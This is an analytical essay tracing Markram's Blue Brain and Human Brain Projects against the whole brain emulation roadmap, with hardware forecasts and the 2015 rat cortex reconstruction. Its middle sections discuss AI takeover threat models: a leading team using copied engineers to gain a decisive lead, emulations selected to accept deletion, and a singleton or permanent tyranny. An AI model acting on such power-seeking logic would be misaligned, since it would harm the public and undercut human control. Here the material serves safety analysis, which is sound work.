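# What Henry Markram's brain simulation program implies for whole brain emulation and AI

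## 2005 to 2008: the Blue Brain Project and the first roadmap for brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a computer model that reproduces the brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as the brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The proposal matters to artificial intelligence (AI) research because a working emulation of a person would be a program with human abilities, which its owners could copy and perhaps run faster than a biological brain.

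Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, came to brain simulation as an experimenter who wanted to understand brain tissue. In July 2005, EPFL and IBM launched his Blue Brain Project to simulate mammalian brains in biological detail. The project ran until the end of 2024. In 2009, Markram said that a human brain could be built in a computer within a decade, and in 2013 he won European funding for a much larger Human Brain Project. Writers on advanced AI noticed Blue Brain early, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was using its numbers within months of the launch.

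### A column of rat cortex

Markram had trained under Bert Sakmann, who won a Nobel Prize for the patch clamp, a technique for recording the electrical activity of a single neuron through a fine glass pipette. Markram advanced the technique by patching several neurons at once to record how they interacted. He told the journalist Jonah Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, that he had been unable to understand even two connected neurons, and that he hoped to understand the brain by building a model of it from scratch.

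Markram set out to model one neocortical column of a two-week-old rat. The column is a cylinder of tissue about half a millimeter across and 1.5 millimeters tall, in the part of the cortex that handles touch, and it contains about 10,000 neurons. He used an IBM Blue Gene/L with 8,192 processors and a peak speed of 22.4 teraflops, or 22.4 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). He chose such a young rat largely because neurons are easy to see in tissue of that age and his laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of them. He also believed that columns resemble one another closely enough for one to serve as a template for other regions, ages and species.

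Markram's team planned to build the simulated column from a sample of real neurons instead of scanning a whole column. They had traced the neurons' branching shapes in slices of tissue and would repair the branches that slicing had cut. Software would then use the statistics of each anatomical type to generate as many varied copies as the column required. Each copy received models of ion channels, the proteins that let current through a cell's membrane, and a fitting program adjusted these models until the simulated cell fired like recorded cells of its type.

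A second program placed the neurons in their layers according to specified numbers and proportions. It searched for every point where the output fiber of one cell touched a receiving branch of another, and it shifted and rotated the cells until the pattern of touches matched laboratory statistics. Measured connection probabilities determined which touches became synapses, between 10 and 50 million of them. The synapses also got their strengths and short-term dynamics from recordings, along with rules for plasticity, the lasting changes by which a brain learns. The team assigned roughly one neuron to each processor, and messages between processors stood in for nerve fibers. The result was a statistical reconstruction of typical tissue rather than a copy of any one rat's.

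In 2006, Markram suggested that all of AI and robotics, and even the most advanced models of brain function, might amount to collections of "if this, then that" conditions, which he called linear intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used routines of this form to consider some 200 million moves a second. Markram thought learning algorithms were no different, because they only let a system pick up more conditions by itself. In biology, by contrast, he saw new kinds of properties appear at each level. Molecules have properties that their atoms lack, and cells have properties that their proteins lack. He thought that interacting neurons might produce further changes of this kind, and that a sufficiently faithful model would let researchers retrace them.

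This part of the case seems weak. Blue Gene's processors also executed ordinary conditional instructions, so any difference had to lie in what the instructions described. Markram offered no test for telling an emergent intelligence from a well-trained network. His objection to simplified neural networks was better. He pointed out that there are many ways to engineer a function, so a model that performs one is poor evidence of how the brain does it. That gives neuroscientists a reason to want detail, but an engineer who only wants the function doesn't need to care how the brain performs it.

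In 2006, Markram expected an accurate column to take two years and a whole brain at the level of cells to take probably a decade. He said he might be wrong by a decade or two. He estimated that a human brain in the same detail would take about a million times more computing power, but that better algorithms might reduce this by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and specialized chips could reduce it by several more factors of ten. By this estimate, existing technology might in principle be enough.

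By early 2008 Markram was telling Lehrer that "the column has been built and it runs" and that only computers limited the project. If computers kept improving at the same pace, he expected one machine to run a model of the whole human brain within a decade. In *École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne builds the first biologically accurate, functional model* (2008), IBM gave its customers an earlier date, 2015, for the school's planned model of the human brain. Markram also said that a brain built correctly would "do everything", including self-consciousness, although Blue Brain staff later wrote in the project's *FAQ* that simulating consciousness had never been a goal.

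Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had declared the project "bound to fail" because the mind was too mysterious to model. Lehrer thought the running column had mostly proved the skeptics wrong, but his own reporting gives some reason for caution. When the team first tried to program in the published data on ion channels, the experiments contradicted one another so badly that, in Markram's words, the computer was "just churning out crap". The team had to measure the channels again, using a robot that patched cells day and night. The published data were this inconsistent for just one kind of component in one of the best-studied parts of the rodent brain, and a faster computer would not have helped.

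### Bostrom's upper bound

Blue Brain first appeared in the literature on advanced AI in a discussion of hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had tried to estimate when machines might far surpass the best human minds in practically every field. It used two estimates of the brain's computing power. One multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits per signal, giving roughly 10^17 operations per second. The other, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of the retina with computer vision programs, was 10^14. For software, Bostrom proposed using the brain's learning rules and initial architecture, which he guessed neuroscience might uncover in about fifteen years. This approach would borrow the brain's principles without requiring a copy of any particular brain.

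He added a postscript about Blue Brain to the paper on October 30, 2005. If the project succeeded, he wrote, it would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. If a model that includes the currents in every branch of every neuron does all that the tissue does, then intelligence cannot require more computation per neuron than that model uses, and it may require far less.

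Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed for the entire brain is a tenth of what his own figures imply. He put the machine at 22.8 × 10^12 FLOPS, a little above Markram's figure. Divided among 10^4 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^9 FLOPS each. His total of about 2 × 10^19 FLOPS fits a brain of 10^10 neurons, but his paper gives the human brain 10^11, which makes the total 2 × 10^20. He does not show the step, so it is hard to know whether he made a mistake or had another neuron count in mind. Markram's millionfold estimate happens to match the lower total because he assumed that the same machine could hold up to 100,000 neurons. The discrepancy has a modest effect, since Bostrom reckoned that a factor of ten in required computing power moves the date by three to five years.

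A larger difficulty is what would count as success. A simulated column that runs in real time shows that the computer is fast enough for the model. It is evidence about intelligence only if the column also processes information as living tissue does and nothing essential is missing when columns are joined into a brain. Even a firm bound on computing power leaves open where the data for the other 99.99999 percent of the neurons would come from.

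In the same postscript, Bostrom separately discussed copying an individual brain, which he treated as an extreme version of learning from biology that advanced nanotechnology might one day allow. He called such a copy, run on a fast computer, "weakly superintelligent", meaning that it would be faster than the original but no cleverer. Its makers might then improve its architecture. In March 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

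### What counts as an emulation

In May 2007, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gathered specialists in brain scanning, computing and computational neuroscience for a two-day workshop. Markram is not on their list of participants. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the resulting report, tries to turn the science-fiction idea of copying a brain into a list of technologies, uncertainties and experiments.

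Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation as having only some of the relevant properties of the original, and an emulation as having all of them. In their stricter version, a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if its internal rule is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

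They do not think that emulation requires an understanding of how the brain produces thought. It requires a database of the parts and their connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Their criteria for success start from the database:

- 1a, a parts list: an inventory of all objects at a given size, with their properties and interactions.
- 1b, a complete scan: a high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a brain.
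- 2, a brain database: the scan and the parts list combined.
- 3, a functional brain emulation: the model shows basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state.
- 4, a species-generic emulation: the full range of behavior and learning typical of the species.
- 5, an individual emulation: activity closer to that of the scanned brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills.

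Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave aside the further criteria, which concern social roles, conscious experience and personal identity. Criterion 4 is arguably the one that matters for AI, because an emulation of a generic human brain that could learn anything a person can would be human-level AI, even if it didn't copy any particular person.

The roadmap describes eleven levels of emulation, from whole functional modules at level 1 to quantum states at level 11. Level 4 represents neurons as units that fire, with connections and changing synapses. Level 5 divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks their ion channels, voltages and currents. Blue Brain's column belongs at level 5. Most workshop participants expected the level of detail needed for whole brain emulation to be between 4 and 6, though two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which include the states or positions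 of protein complexes.

Emulating a brain at any level above individual atoms relies on scale separation, the assumption that below some level the brain's finer workings can be summarized without changing its behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a laser, whose large-scale behavior physicists can predict without following every atom, with a turbulent fluid, where they cannot leave out the small scale. No one knows which of the two a brain resembles. Experimenters have shifted an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small causes can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists.

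### From scan to computer

The roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain, slicing it and imaging every slice, probably by electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers, since the thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide. Translation means tracing each fiber through the images, finding the synapses, identifying the cell types and working out how strongly each part acts on the next. The result must include more than the connectome, the complete wiring diagram, because wiring alone does not determine how the components behave. Simulation means running the model, together with a body and surroundings simple enough to add little to the computing required.

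Sandberg and Bostrom could extrapolate a trend only for the computers. They counted the parts at each level, multiplied by the operations each part needs, and estimated when $1 million would buy that much computing. Estimates based on supercomputers gave earlier dates than those based on commodity machines.

| Level of emulation | FLOPS for a human brain | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, commodity trend |
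|---|---|---|---|
| 4: firing neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: compartments and ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: adds metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8: adds states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |

They roughly concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The table supports this on the supercomputer trend. On the commodity trend, it holds only for a very well-funded project. A $1 billion budget brings the level 5 date forward by 19 years, to 2049.

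The level 5 figure is also 500 times the bound that Bostrom had hoped to get from Blue Brain three years earlier, or 50 times after the correction. Most of the gap comes from how finely each model divides a neuron. The roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron, while Blue Brain's neurons had about 400, according to Lehrer. If Blue Brain's machine ran at full speed in real time, that works out to about 6 million FLOPS per compartment, compared with 10 million in the roadmap. The two estimates therefore nearly agree on the computation each compartment needs but differ on how many compartments a brain needs, a biological question that Blue Brain's hardware could not settle.

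All these years are estimates of when the hardware will be available. Sandberg and Bostrom say that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities are most likely to limit progress, but elsewhere they call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue". There is no trend from which to predict when that problem will be solved, so a forecast of emulation based on the price of computers assumes that it will be solved by the time the hardware is ready.

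### Two different plans

Blue Brain has a small place in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and they did not base their forecast on Markram's progress. The project gets one two-sentence paragraph among examples of current large-scale simulations. Another team had already run a larger one, with 22 million simpler neurons, on a Blue Gene. In the table of simulations at the back, the entry for Markram's column has no running speed and is marked "Not documented?"

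By the roadmap's definitions, the Blue Brain column was a simulation. The roadmap describes a model of a whole organism built from data about its species as a useful milestone but "not a true emulation", because it is not based on any individual. Blue Brain applied the same approach to a piece of cortex. The roadmap proposes testing an emulation of a trained insect or snail by checking for the trained response. A statistical reconstruction could not be tested this way, because it has no original whose memories it could have kept.

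That difference also affects how each plan depends on plasticity. An emulation would start with whatever the scanned brain had learned, but it would still need working plasticity. Without it, the result would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia". A brain assembled from averages has learned nothing and must acquire every skill after it is switched on, so its rules for learning and development have to be right from the beginning. Markram saw the need for experience, and planned to put a simulated rat brain into a robot so that it could develop as a real rat does.

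The two plans also began with different animals. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to demonstrate the whole process, from scan to behavior, in a tiny animal such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and then move to insects, mice, larger mammals and people. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. Markram started with the mammalian cortex, for which he had data, and expected to scale up. His approach promised earlier results about mammals, but it delayed the test that matters most for emulation, which is whether a complete nervous system copied into software behaves like the animal it came from.

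### A goal with a measurable distance

Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that emulation has a general advantage over AI because its goal appears well defined and might be reachable with extrapolations of current technology. They wrote that AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success".

The claim is most convincing for the sequence of animals, because it is clear whether anyone has emulated a worm, and a mouse is plainly further along. It is less convincing for the dates, because the distance to a human emulation depends on the level of detail required. Computing demand grows ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6, a difference of 25 years even on the faster trend. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that the technologies specific to emulation, such as handling large volumes of tissue and inferring function from images, are the hardest to forecast, because few researchers work on them and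 no large market pays for them. The progress that could be measured was mostly in computing power, which the computer industry would increase anyway.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* did not assume that emulation would come before AI. Success with parts of the program could advance AI, for instance if researchers learned to run the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. This would be neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular person's brain. If human-level AI came first by any route, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would disappear, though such an AI might also speed up the neuroscience that emulation needs.

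## 2009 to 2016: the ten-year promise and the case for emulation before other AI

Markram made his best-known forecast on July 22, 2009, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. In his talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), he described the rat column as a proof of concept that his team was now scaling up to the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if the team succeeded, it would send TED "a hologram to talk to you". Orbiter (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

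In 2006 he had allowed for an error of a decade or two. In the 2009 talk he gave no such margin, but he soon attached a condition. In an interview with Kushner (2010), in *The Man Who Builds Brains*, he said that the technology would permit a human brain model within ten years and that the only practical limit was funding. The computers alone might cost up to a billion dollars, and collecting data on an industrial scale would add enormously to that. He also predicted a whole rat brain in three years, with a detailed molecular-level model of its 200 million neurons. By June 2012 the forecast had become much looser. According to the summary printed with an article by Markram (2012) in *Scientific American*, by 2020 digital brains might represent the inner workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain".

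### The promise against the roadmap's dates

We can use the 2008 roadmap to check how much of this was plausible. The comparison below sets Markram's dates against the roadmap's hardware dates, with Sandberg and Bostrom's own adjustments for a $1 billion budget and for a rat's smaller brain.

| Model | Markram's date | Hardware date, supercomputer trend, $1 billion | Hardware date, commodity trend, $1 billion |
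|---|---|---|---|
| Rat brain, compartments and ion channels | 2013 | 2012 | 2033 |
| Rat brain, with metabolites and neurotransmitters | 2013 | 2023 | 2052 |
| Human brain, compartments and ion channels | 2019 | 2022 | 2049 |

Under the faster hardware trend, and with the funding he asked for, Markram was only slightly optimistic about when computers could run cell-level models. His date for a molecular-level model of a rat brain was about ten years too early. These assessments consider only hardware, and Markram also had no scan of a whole brain and did not plan to wait for one.

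Markram answered in the Kushner interview that a modeler doesn't need all the data. Once 5 or 10 percent is in place, he said, it constrains almost everything else, and the work speeds up as constraints accumulate. If true, this would remove most of the obstacle, and it has some basis, since the shapes and positions of neurons limit where synapses can form. But Markram gave no measurement to support the percentages. Constraints of this kind can also fill in only what is typical of the species, and he stressed in the TED talk that, although people share the overall pattern of circuitry, no neuron in his brain was the same as one in anybody else's.

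The hologram promise was therefore stranger than it sounded, because a brain built from averages would not know any language. If the simulated brain ran in real time and learned at a child's pace, the team would have had to finish it a couple of years before the deadline and then teach it to speak.

### What was supposed to emerge

Markram thought that perception and eventually consciousness would appear in the model without anyone programming them. At TED he said that when his team stimulated the column and looked at its electrical activity as a whole, they saw "ghost-like structures". He called these electrical objects and said they held all the information about the stimulus. The next step would be to project them into "perceptual space", so that a viewer could step inside the reality the column was creating. He acknowledged that nobody had trained the column to create any specific reality.

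This is weak evidence that the column perceived anything. Any circuit driven by a stimulus will carry some trace of it, as a microphone cable carries a trace of a voice. To establish perception, the team would at least have needed to show that the column used the information for something.

Markram gave Kushner better evidence. As the team made the circuit more biological, it began to produce gamma oscillations, a rhythm of 40 to 80 cycles a second that nobody had deliberately built in. According to one theory, this rhythm binds perceptions together and so underlies consciousness. Markram did not think Blue Brain was conscious yet. He compared consciousness to a change of phase, like a liquid becoming a gas, and hoped to find out how much detail was needed before it appeared. Producing the rhythm was a success for the model as a model of tissue. But much simpler networks of excitatory and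 inhibitory neurons also produce gamma rhythms, so it was weak evidence that the extra detail mattered, and weaker evidence about consciousness.

He also rejected the usual view that the brain stores a memory as a lasting imprint in its synapses. He told Kushner that synapses change all the time, yet people keep memories from childhood. If he was right, emulation in the roadmap's sense would be harder, because scanning a preserved brain captures its structure at one moment and the engineers would not know which features of that structure held the memories. He did not discuss this consequence, which mattered less for his own plan because he was not trying to preserve anyone's memories.

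### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Markram's stated reasons for building a brain were scientific and medical. Other writers cared about emulation because of what would follow if it worked, and asked whether it would be better if emulation arrived before other advanced AI.

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University had worked on the question since 1994. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he thought engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a scenario deserved study if it had at least a one percent chance of happening, and that brain emulation did.

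In his economic argument, training a human worker takes decades, but a trained emulation can be copied for the price of the computer that runs the copy. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody profits by making another. More copies push wages down and hardware prices up until wages just cover the cost of running an emulation. Biological people who live by selling their labor could not compete at that wage, though those who owned computers or other capital might become rich. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites models of this kind from Hanson in which the economy might double every few weeks.

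In late 2008, before the TED talk, Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. Hanson used emulations as his test case because he understood that scenario best. He expected several teams to make similar progress and trade to spread the gains, so even explosive growth would not give one project control of the world. Yudkowsky thought the important case was an AI that could rewrite its own design, which might turn a small lead into a large one.

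Carl Shulman, who also contributed to the debate, pointed out that emulation did not clearly support Hanson's side. The first team to succeed would employ some of the world's best emulation engineers, and it could scan them and have many copies of them improve the software. How fast the team increased its lead would then depend on how much computing power it had when it succeeded.

### Motives that survive copying

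Emulation is attractive as a route to AI mainly because an emulated person would start with human values. Shulman's paper is largely about why that might not be enough.

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A company could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy once it had the result. Shulman estimates that this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The company could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best performers. An emulation that feared deletion would resist these practices, while one that regarded its copies as itself would accept them. In a market where wages barely cover hardware, emulations that accept deletion could outbid those that resist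 it.

The same logic applies between states. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for a society of self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism would only lose hardware temporarily.

So competition could select for unusual human motives even if every emulation began as a faithful copy. But Shulman saw an advantage in saved copies, whose values stay stable. Rival groups could staff joint inspection teams with copies that each side trusted and regularly restore them from the saved versions. This would make it easier to enforce treaties or form a "singleton", a single authority able to control the competition, but also easier to establish a permanent tyranny. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson read the paper as additional support for the Singularity Institute's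 belief that one powerful mind would soon rule the world.

Shulman took his estimate that emulation might be feasible by mid-century from the 2008 roadmap. He cites neither Markram nor Blue Brain, and his argument does not depend on whether a simulated rat column worked.

### Bostrom's case for and against

Shulman also argued, with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, that emulation could make later AI safer. Salamon presented the idea as joint work in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They considered emulation "not a stable resting point", because other AI would eventually follow, but thought emulations might help to build that AI safely.

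Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) adds a reason to expect the instability. It lists advantages of software minds over biological ones, including that their owners can copy them, speed them up and edit them. An emulation has all three from the start, and each edit takes it a little further from the human whose behavior made it seem trustworthy.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the question most fully. Chapter 2 presents emulation as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the chapter, lists the others as AI, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. Bostrom thought emulation depended more on technology and less on theoretical insight than AI did. He did not expect emulation soon because several of the technologies it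 required were missing. He thought an AI breakthrough was harder to rule out because it might need only a new idea.

Chapter 14 asks whether anyone should try to speed emulation up. Bostrom considers three possible advantages.

The first is that people would understand an emulation's performance better, because they have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. But that experience covers unmodified humans at normal speed, so it is a poor guide to a mind altered to be more capable. Engineers might also be able to design an AI from scratch to be easier to understand.

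Another argument for emulation is that it would inherit human motives. Bostrom doubts this argument, partly because a slightly inaccurate emulation might have slightly wrong motives, and partly because people are not reliably good when they acquire great power.

The last advantage is a slower takeoff. If early emulations are expensive and run slowly, society has more time to respond. A slow takeoff also gives more groups time to build their own emulations, and the pressures Shulman describes become stronger with many competitors.

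None of these replies shows that emulation would be worse than other AI. I put more weight on Bostrom's two further objections, which concern what happens on the way to emulation and after it.

Researchers working toward emulation would learn a great deal about how the brain works, and someone might use that partial understanding to build neuromorphic AI before anyone had a complete emulation. Bostrom worried that this could be the least safe kind of AI, with neither a whole human's motives nor a design its makers fully understood. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" and might even be worth the risk, but concludes that the research does harm because researchers would partly understand the brain before they could emulate it.

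The other objection is that emulation does not remove the need to deal with AI, so civilization would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of something smarter.

### Two transitions in numbers

Invented risks make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose that the arrival of emulations carries a 5 percent chance, and that AI built afterward carries 12 percent, because emulated researchers have had time to work on safety. The combined risk on the emulation-first path is

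1 − (0.95 × 0.88) = 16.4 percent.

Developing emulation first lowers the total risk by 3.6 percentage points, much less than the drop from 20 to 12 percent in the second transition might suggest. With a 5 percent risk in the first transition, the risk in the second has to fall below about 15.8 percent for the total to be lower. It is uncertain whether it would fall that far. Fast emulations could study the control problem for many subjective years, but they could also speed up work on AI.

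The comparison can also include neuromorphic AI, with an invented risk of 30 percent. If a program aimed at emulation has a 40 percent chance of producing neuromorphic AI first, and otherwise succeeds, its total risk is 0.6 × 16.4 + 0.4 × 30, or 21.8 percent, which is higher than the risk of going straight to AI. The two paths are equally risky when the chance of producing neuromorphic AI first is about 26 percent.

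Even this comparison is too favorable to emulation, because ordinary AI might arrive first and the program would then change nothing. Each percentage point of probability shifted from ordinary AI to emulation arriving first lowers risk by 0.036 percentage points, while each point shifted to neuromorphic AI raises it by 0.1. On these numbers, funding the research would reduce risk only if it were nearly three times as likely to bring about emulation as neuromorphic AI.

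Bostrom did not use these figures, but his conclusion was similar. He thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone who was very pessimistic about humans controlling AI directly, not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and convinced that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. These conditions are hard to meet together. The last one matters especially, because extra funding cannot change the order if one technology is decades ahead.

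### Which technology arrives last

Emulation needs computers, scans and working models of neurons, which may not be ready at the same time. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate which would come last. He generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing from probability distributions for the required level of detail, the project's budget, the future of computing, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. In each scenario, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. Assuming emulation arrives at all, the median date was 2064, with a 2.4 percent chance of arrival before 2040.

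Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and its result for which technology will be ready last depends heavily on the historical computing data used. With one dataset, computers came last in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With another, neuroscience came last in 51 percent, computers in 32 percent and scanning in 17 percent. The median date moved by only five years, to 2059.

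The consequences of each order are more robust than the percentages. If computers come last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can watch the price of a human emulation fall. The first ones will be expensive and few. If neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept getting cheaper, and a breakthrough could come after decades in which the field seemed stuck. A million dollars might then pay for many emulations at once, or for very fast ones. Most of Sandberg's scenarios stay below a thousand emulations per million dollars, but some reach into the billions, and he is unsure how seriously to take those. Shulman's worry about the leading team is most serious when neuroscience comes last, because that team could immediately put a large staff of copied engineers to work.

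If scanning is the last technology to arrive, the same stock of cheap computing will already be available, and a few scanned brains may be copied to make a very large population. Its members would be close copies of one another, and Shulman expected superorganisms to form among such copies.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before fully understanding them may be safer, because the first emulations would then include more people.

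Sandberg mentions the Human Brain Project once, in a footnote listing projects that showed relevant research was already under way. He does not apply his model to Markram's work, but it is fairly easy to apply. Blue Brain worked on neuron models and software for running them on large computers, but did little to advance whole-brain scanning. Had it succeeded, it would have made a late surprise from neuroscience less likely and a scanning bottleneck more likely. By Eckersley and Sandberg's weaker argument, advancing neuron models before scanning is the wrong order. Blue Brain probably had little effect on computing, since IBM was building faster machines anyway.

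Markram might have replied that he didn't need a scan, because he could build a typical human brain from samples. Every copy would then start from that one template, as the same untaught mind. He also told Kushner that researchers would understand the brain's design and function "way before we finish building it". He meant this as encouragement, but for anyone who takes the spillover objection seriously, it means someone could stop copying the brain at that point and start building neuromorphic AI.

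## 2013 to 2024: what the projects delivered, measured against the forecasts

In 2010 Markram told Kushner that funding was the only practical limit on building a human brain model. He won large-scale funding three years later, when the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", which are very large, long-term research programs. Work started in October 2013. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review prepared for the Commission, puts EU funding at €607 million by the project's end in 2023. But Redian News gives €607 million as the total from all sources, with €406 million from the EU, against an original promise of €1 billion. Blue Brain continued separately at EPFL with money from the Swiss federal government.

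In their flagship proposal, the applicants promised a computing infrastructure for brain research that would serve "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". This is looser than the roadmap's sense of emulation, because the applicants had no particular brain to copy and set no standard for deciding when a model behaved like a brain. Neither project produced a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a human brain.

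### The flagship changes course

In July 2014, neuroscientists published an open letter attacking the Human Brain Project's science and organization. The letter soon had more than 800 signatures, according to Scientific American. The project's three-person executive committee, which included Markram, had decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, the fields that study how brain activity produces thought and behavior. This would have removed many of the people best placed to check whether a simulated brain behaved like a real one. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board of directors voted on February 26, 2015 to disband the committee.

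A mediation committee of 27 scientists, chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research center, agreed with the critics on almost every point, with two members dissenting. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* summarized the committee's report in March 2015. The committee objected to the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, notably Markram, and told the directors to break the planned brain simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems.

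The larger ambition remained a stated aim for a while. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists "ultimately to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities as an aim of the phase after the mediation. For the final phase, the list of aims in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* begins with the online research platform EBRAINS and an atlas of the human brain.

The flagship produced coarse models of whole human brains. Its Virtual Brain software treats each brain region as a population of neurons and can take the wiring between regions from a person's own brain scans. One version simulates an epilepsy patient's seizures to help surgeons estimate where they begin, and in 2024 doctors were awaiting the results of a clinical trial. Unlike Blue Brain's models, these are personalized, but they average over all the neurons in a region. That puts them at about level 3 of the roadmap,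 coarser than the levels 4 to 6 that most workshop participants thought emulation would require. Pipa and colleagues wrote that work on connecting the brain's smallest scales to behavior was "still in its early phase".

### A piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain published its main scientific result in the journal *Cell* in October 2015. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimeters of touch cortex from a two-week-old rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Markram had told Lehrer in 2008 that the column was finished and running, but the 2015 paper calls a version with three times as many neurons a "first-draft" reconstruction.

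The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue. Only 2,052 were stained well enough for experts to classify by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types of shape. They also injected current into more than 3,900 cells and distinguished 11 types of firing from the responses. The shape and firing types occur in 207 combinations. To fill the volume, software made variants of the traced cells by slightly changing the angles and lengths of their branches. On average, each traced cell was the basis for about 31 neurons in the model.

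Even the number of cells was uncertain. Published densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, too few to account for the synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000. This is good evidence for Markram's view that combining data in one model exposes errors in them. It also means that some of the published cell counts were wrong by a factor of more than two, ten years into the project and in a tissue chosen because neuroscientists knew it so well.

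Experimenters had measured only some of the possible connections between cell types, so the team generated the wiring by rule:

1. Software found about 638 million places where one cell's output fiber came close to a receiving branch of another.
2. It removed a share of these contacts at random.
3. It removed connections made of too few contacts, since connected neurons in real cortex usually touch at several points.
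4. It removed further connections at random, until the spacing of contacts and the probability of a connection matched laboratory data.

About 6 percent of the contacts survived as synapses, forming some 8 million connections.

The outcome partly supports Markram's claim that a small share of the data constrains nearly all the rest. The generated wiring matched, on average, the number and location of synapses for every connection type that experimenters had studied. But the seven circuits the team built from identical measurements differed in their individual connections, while sharing almost the same statistics. This is fine for studying typical cortex, but it is a serious defect for emulation, because a particular rat had only one wiring, and much of what it had learned may depend on the connections that differ between the circuits.

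### What the tissue did

The simulated circuit behaved like real tissue in several respects. At the calcium concentration usual in laboratory dishes, its neurons fired in slow, synchronized bursts. When the team lowered calcium toward the level in a living brain, the firing became irregular and unsynchronized. They then tested real slices and saw the same change. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper, because the prediction could have failed.

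The team also tried to repeat published experiments on living animals without adjusting the model to fit the results. To imitate the movement of a whisker, they sent a single pulse down 60 incoming fibers. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally responded first, as in living rats, but fewer simulated cells than real ones reduced their firing. The model produced precisely timed sequences of three spikes, and its neurons divided into those that fire in step with the overall population and those that fire independently.

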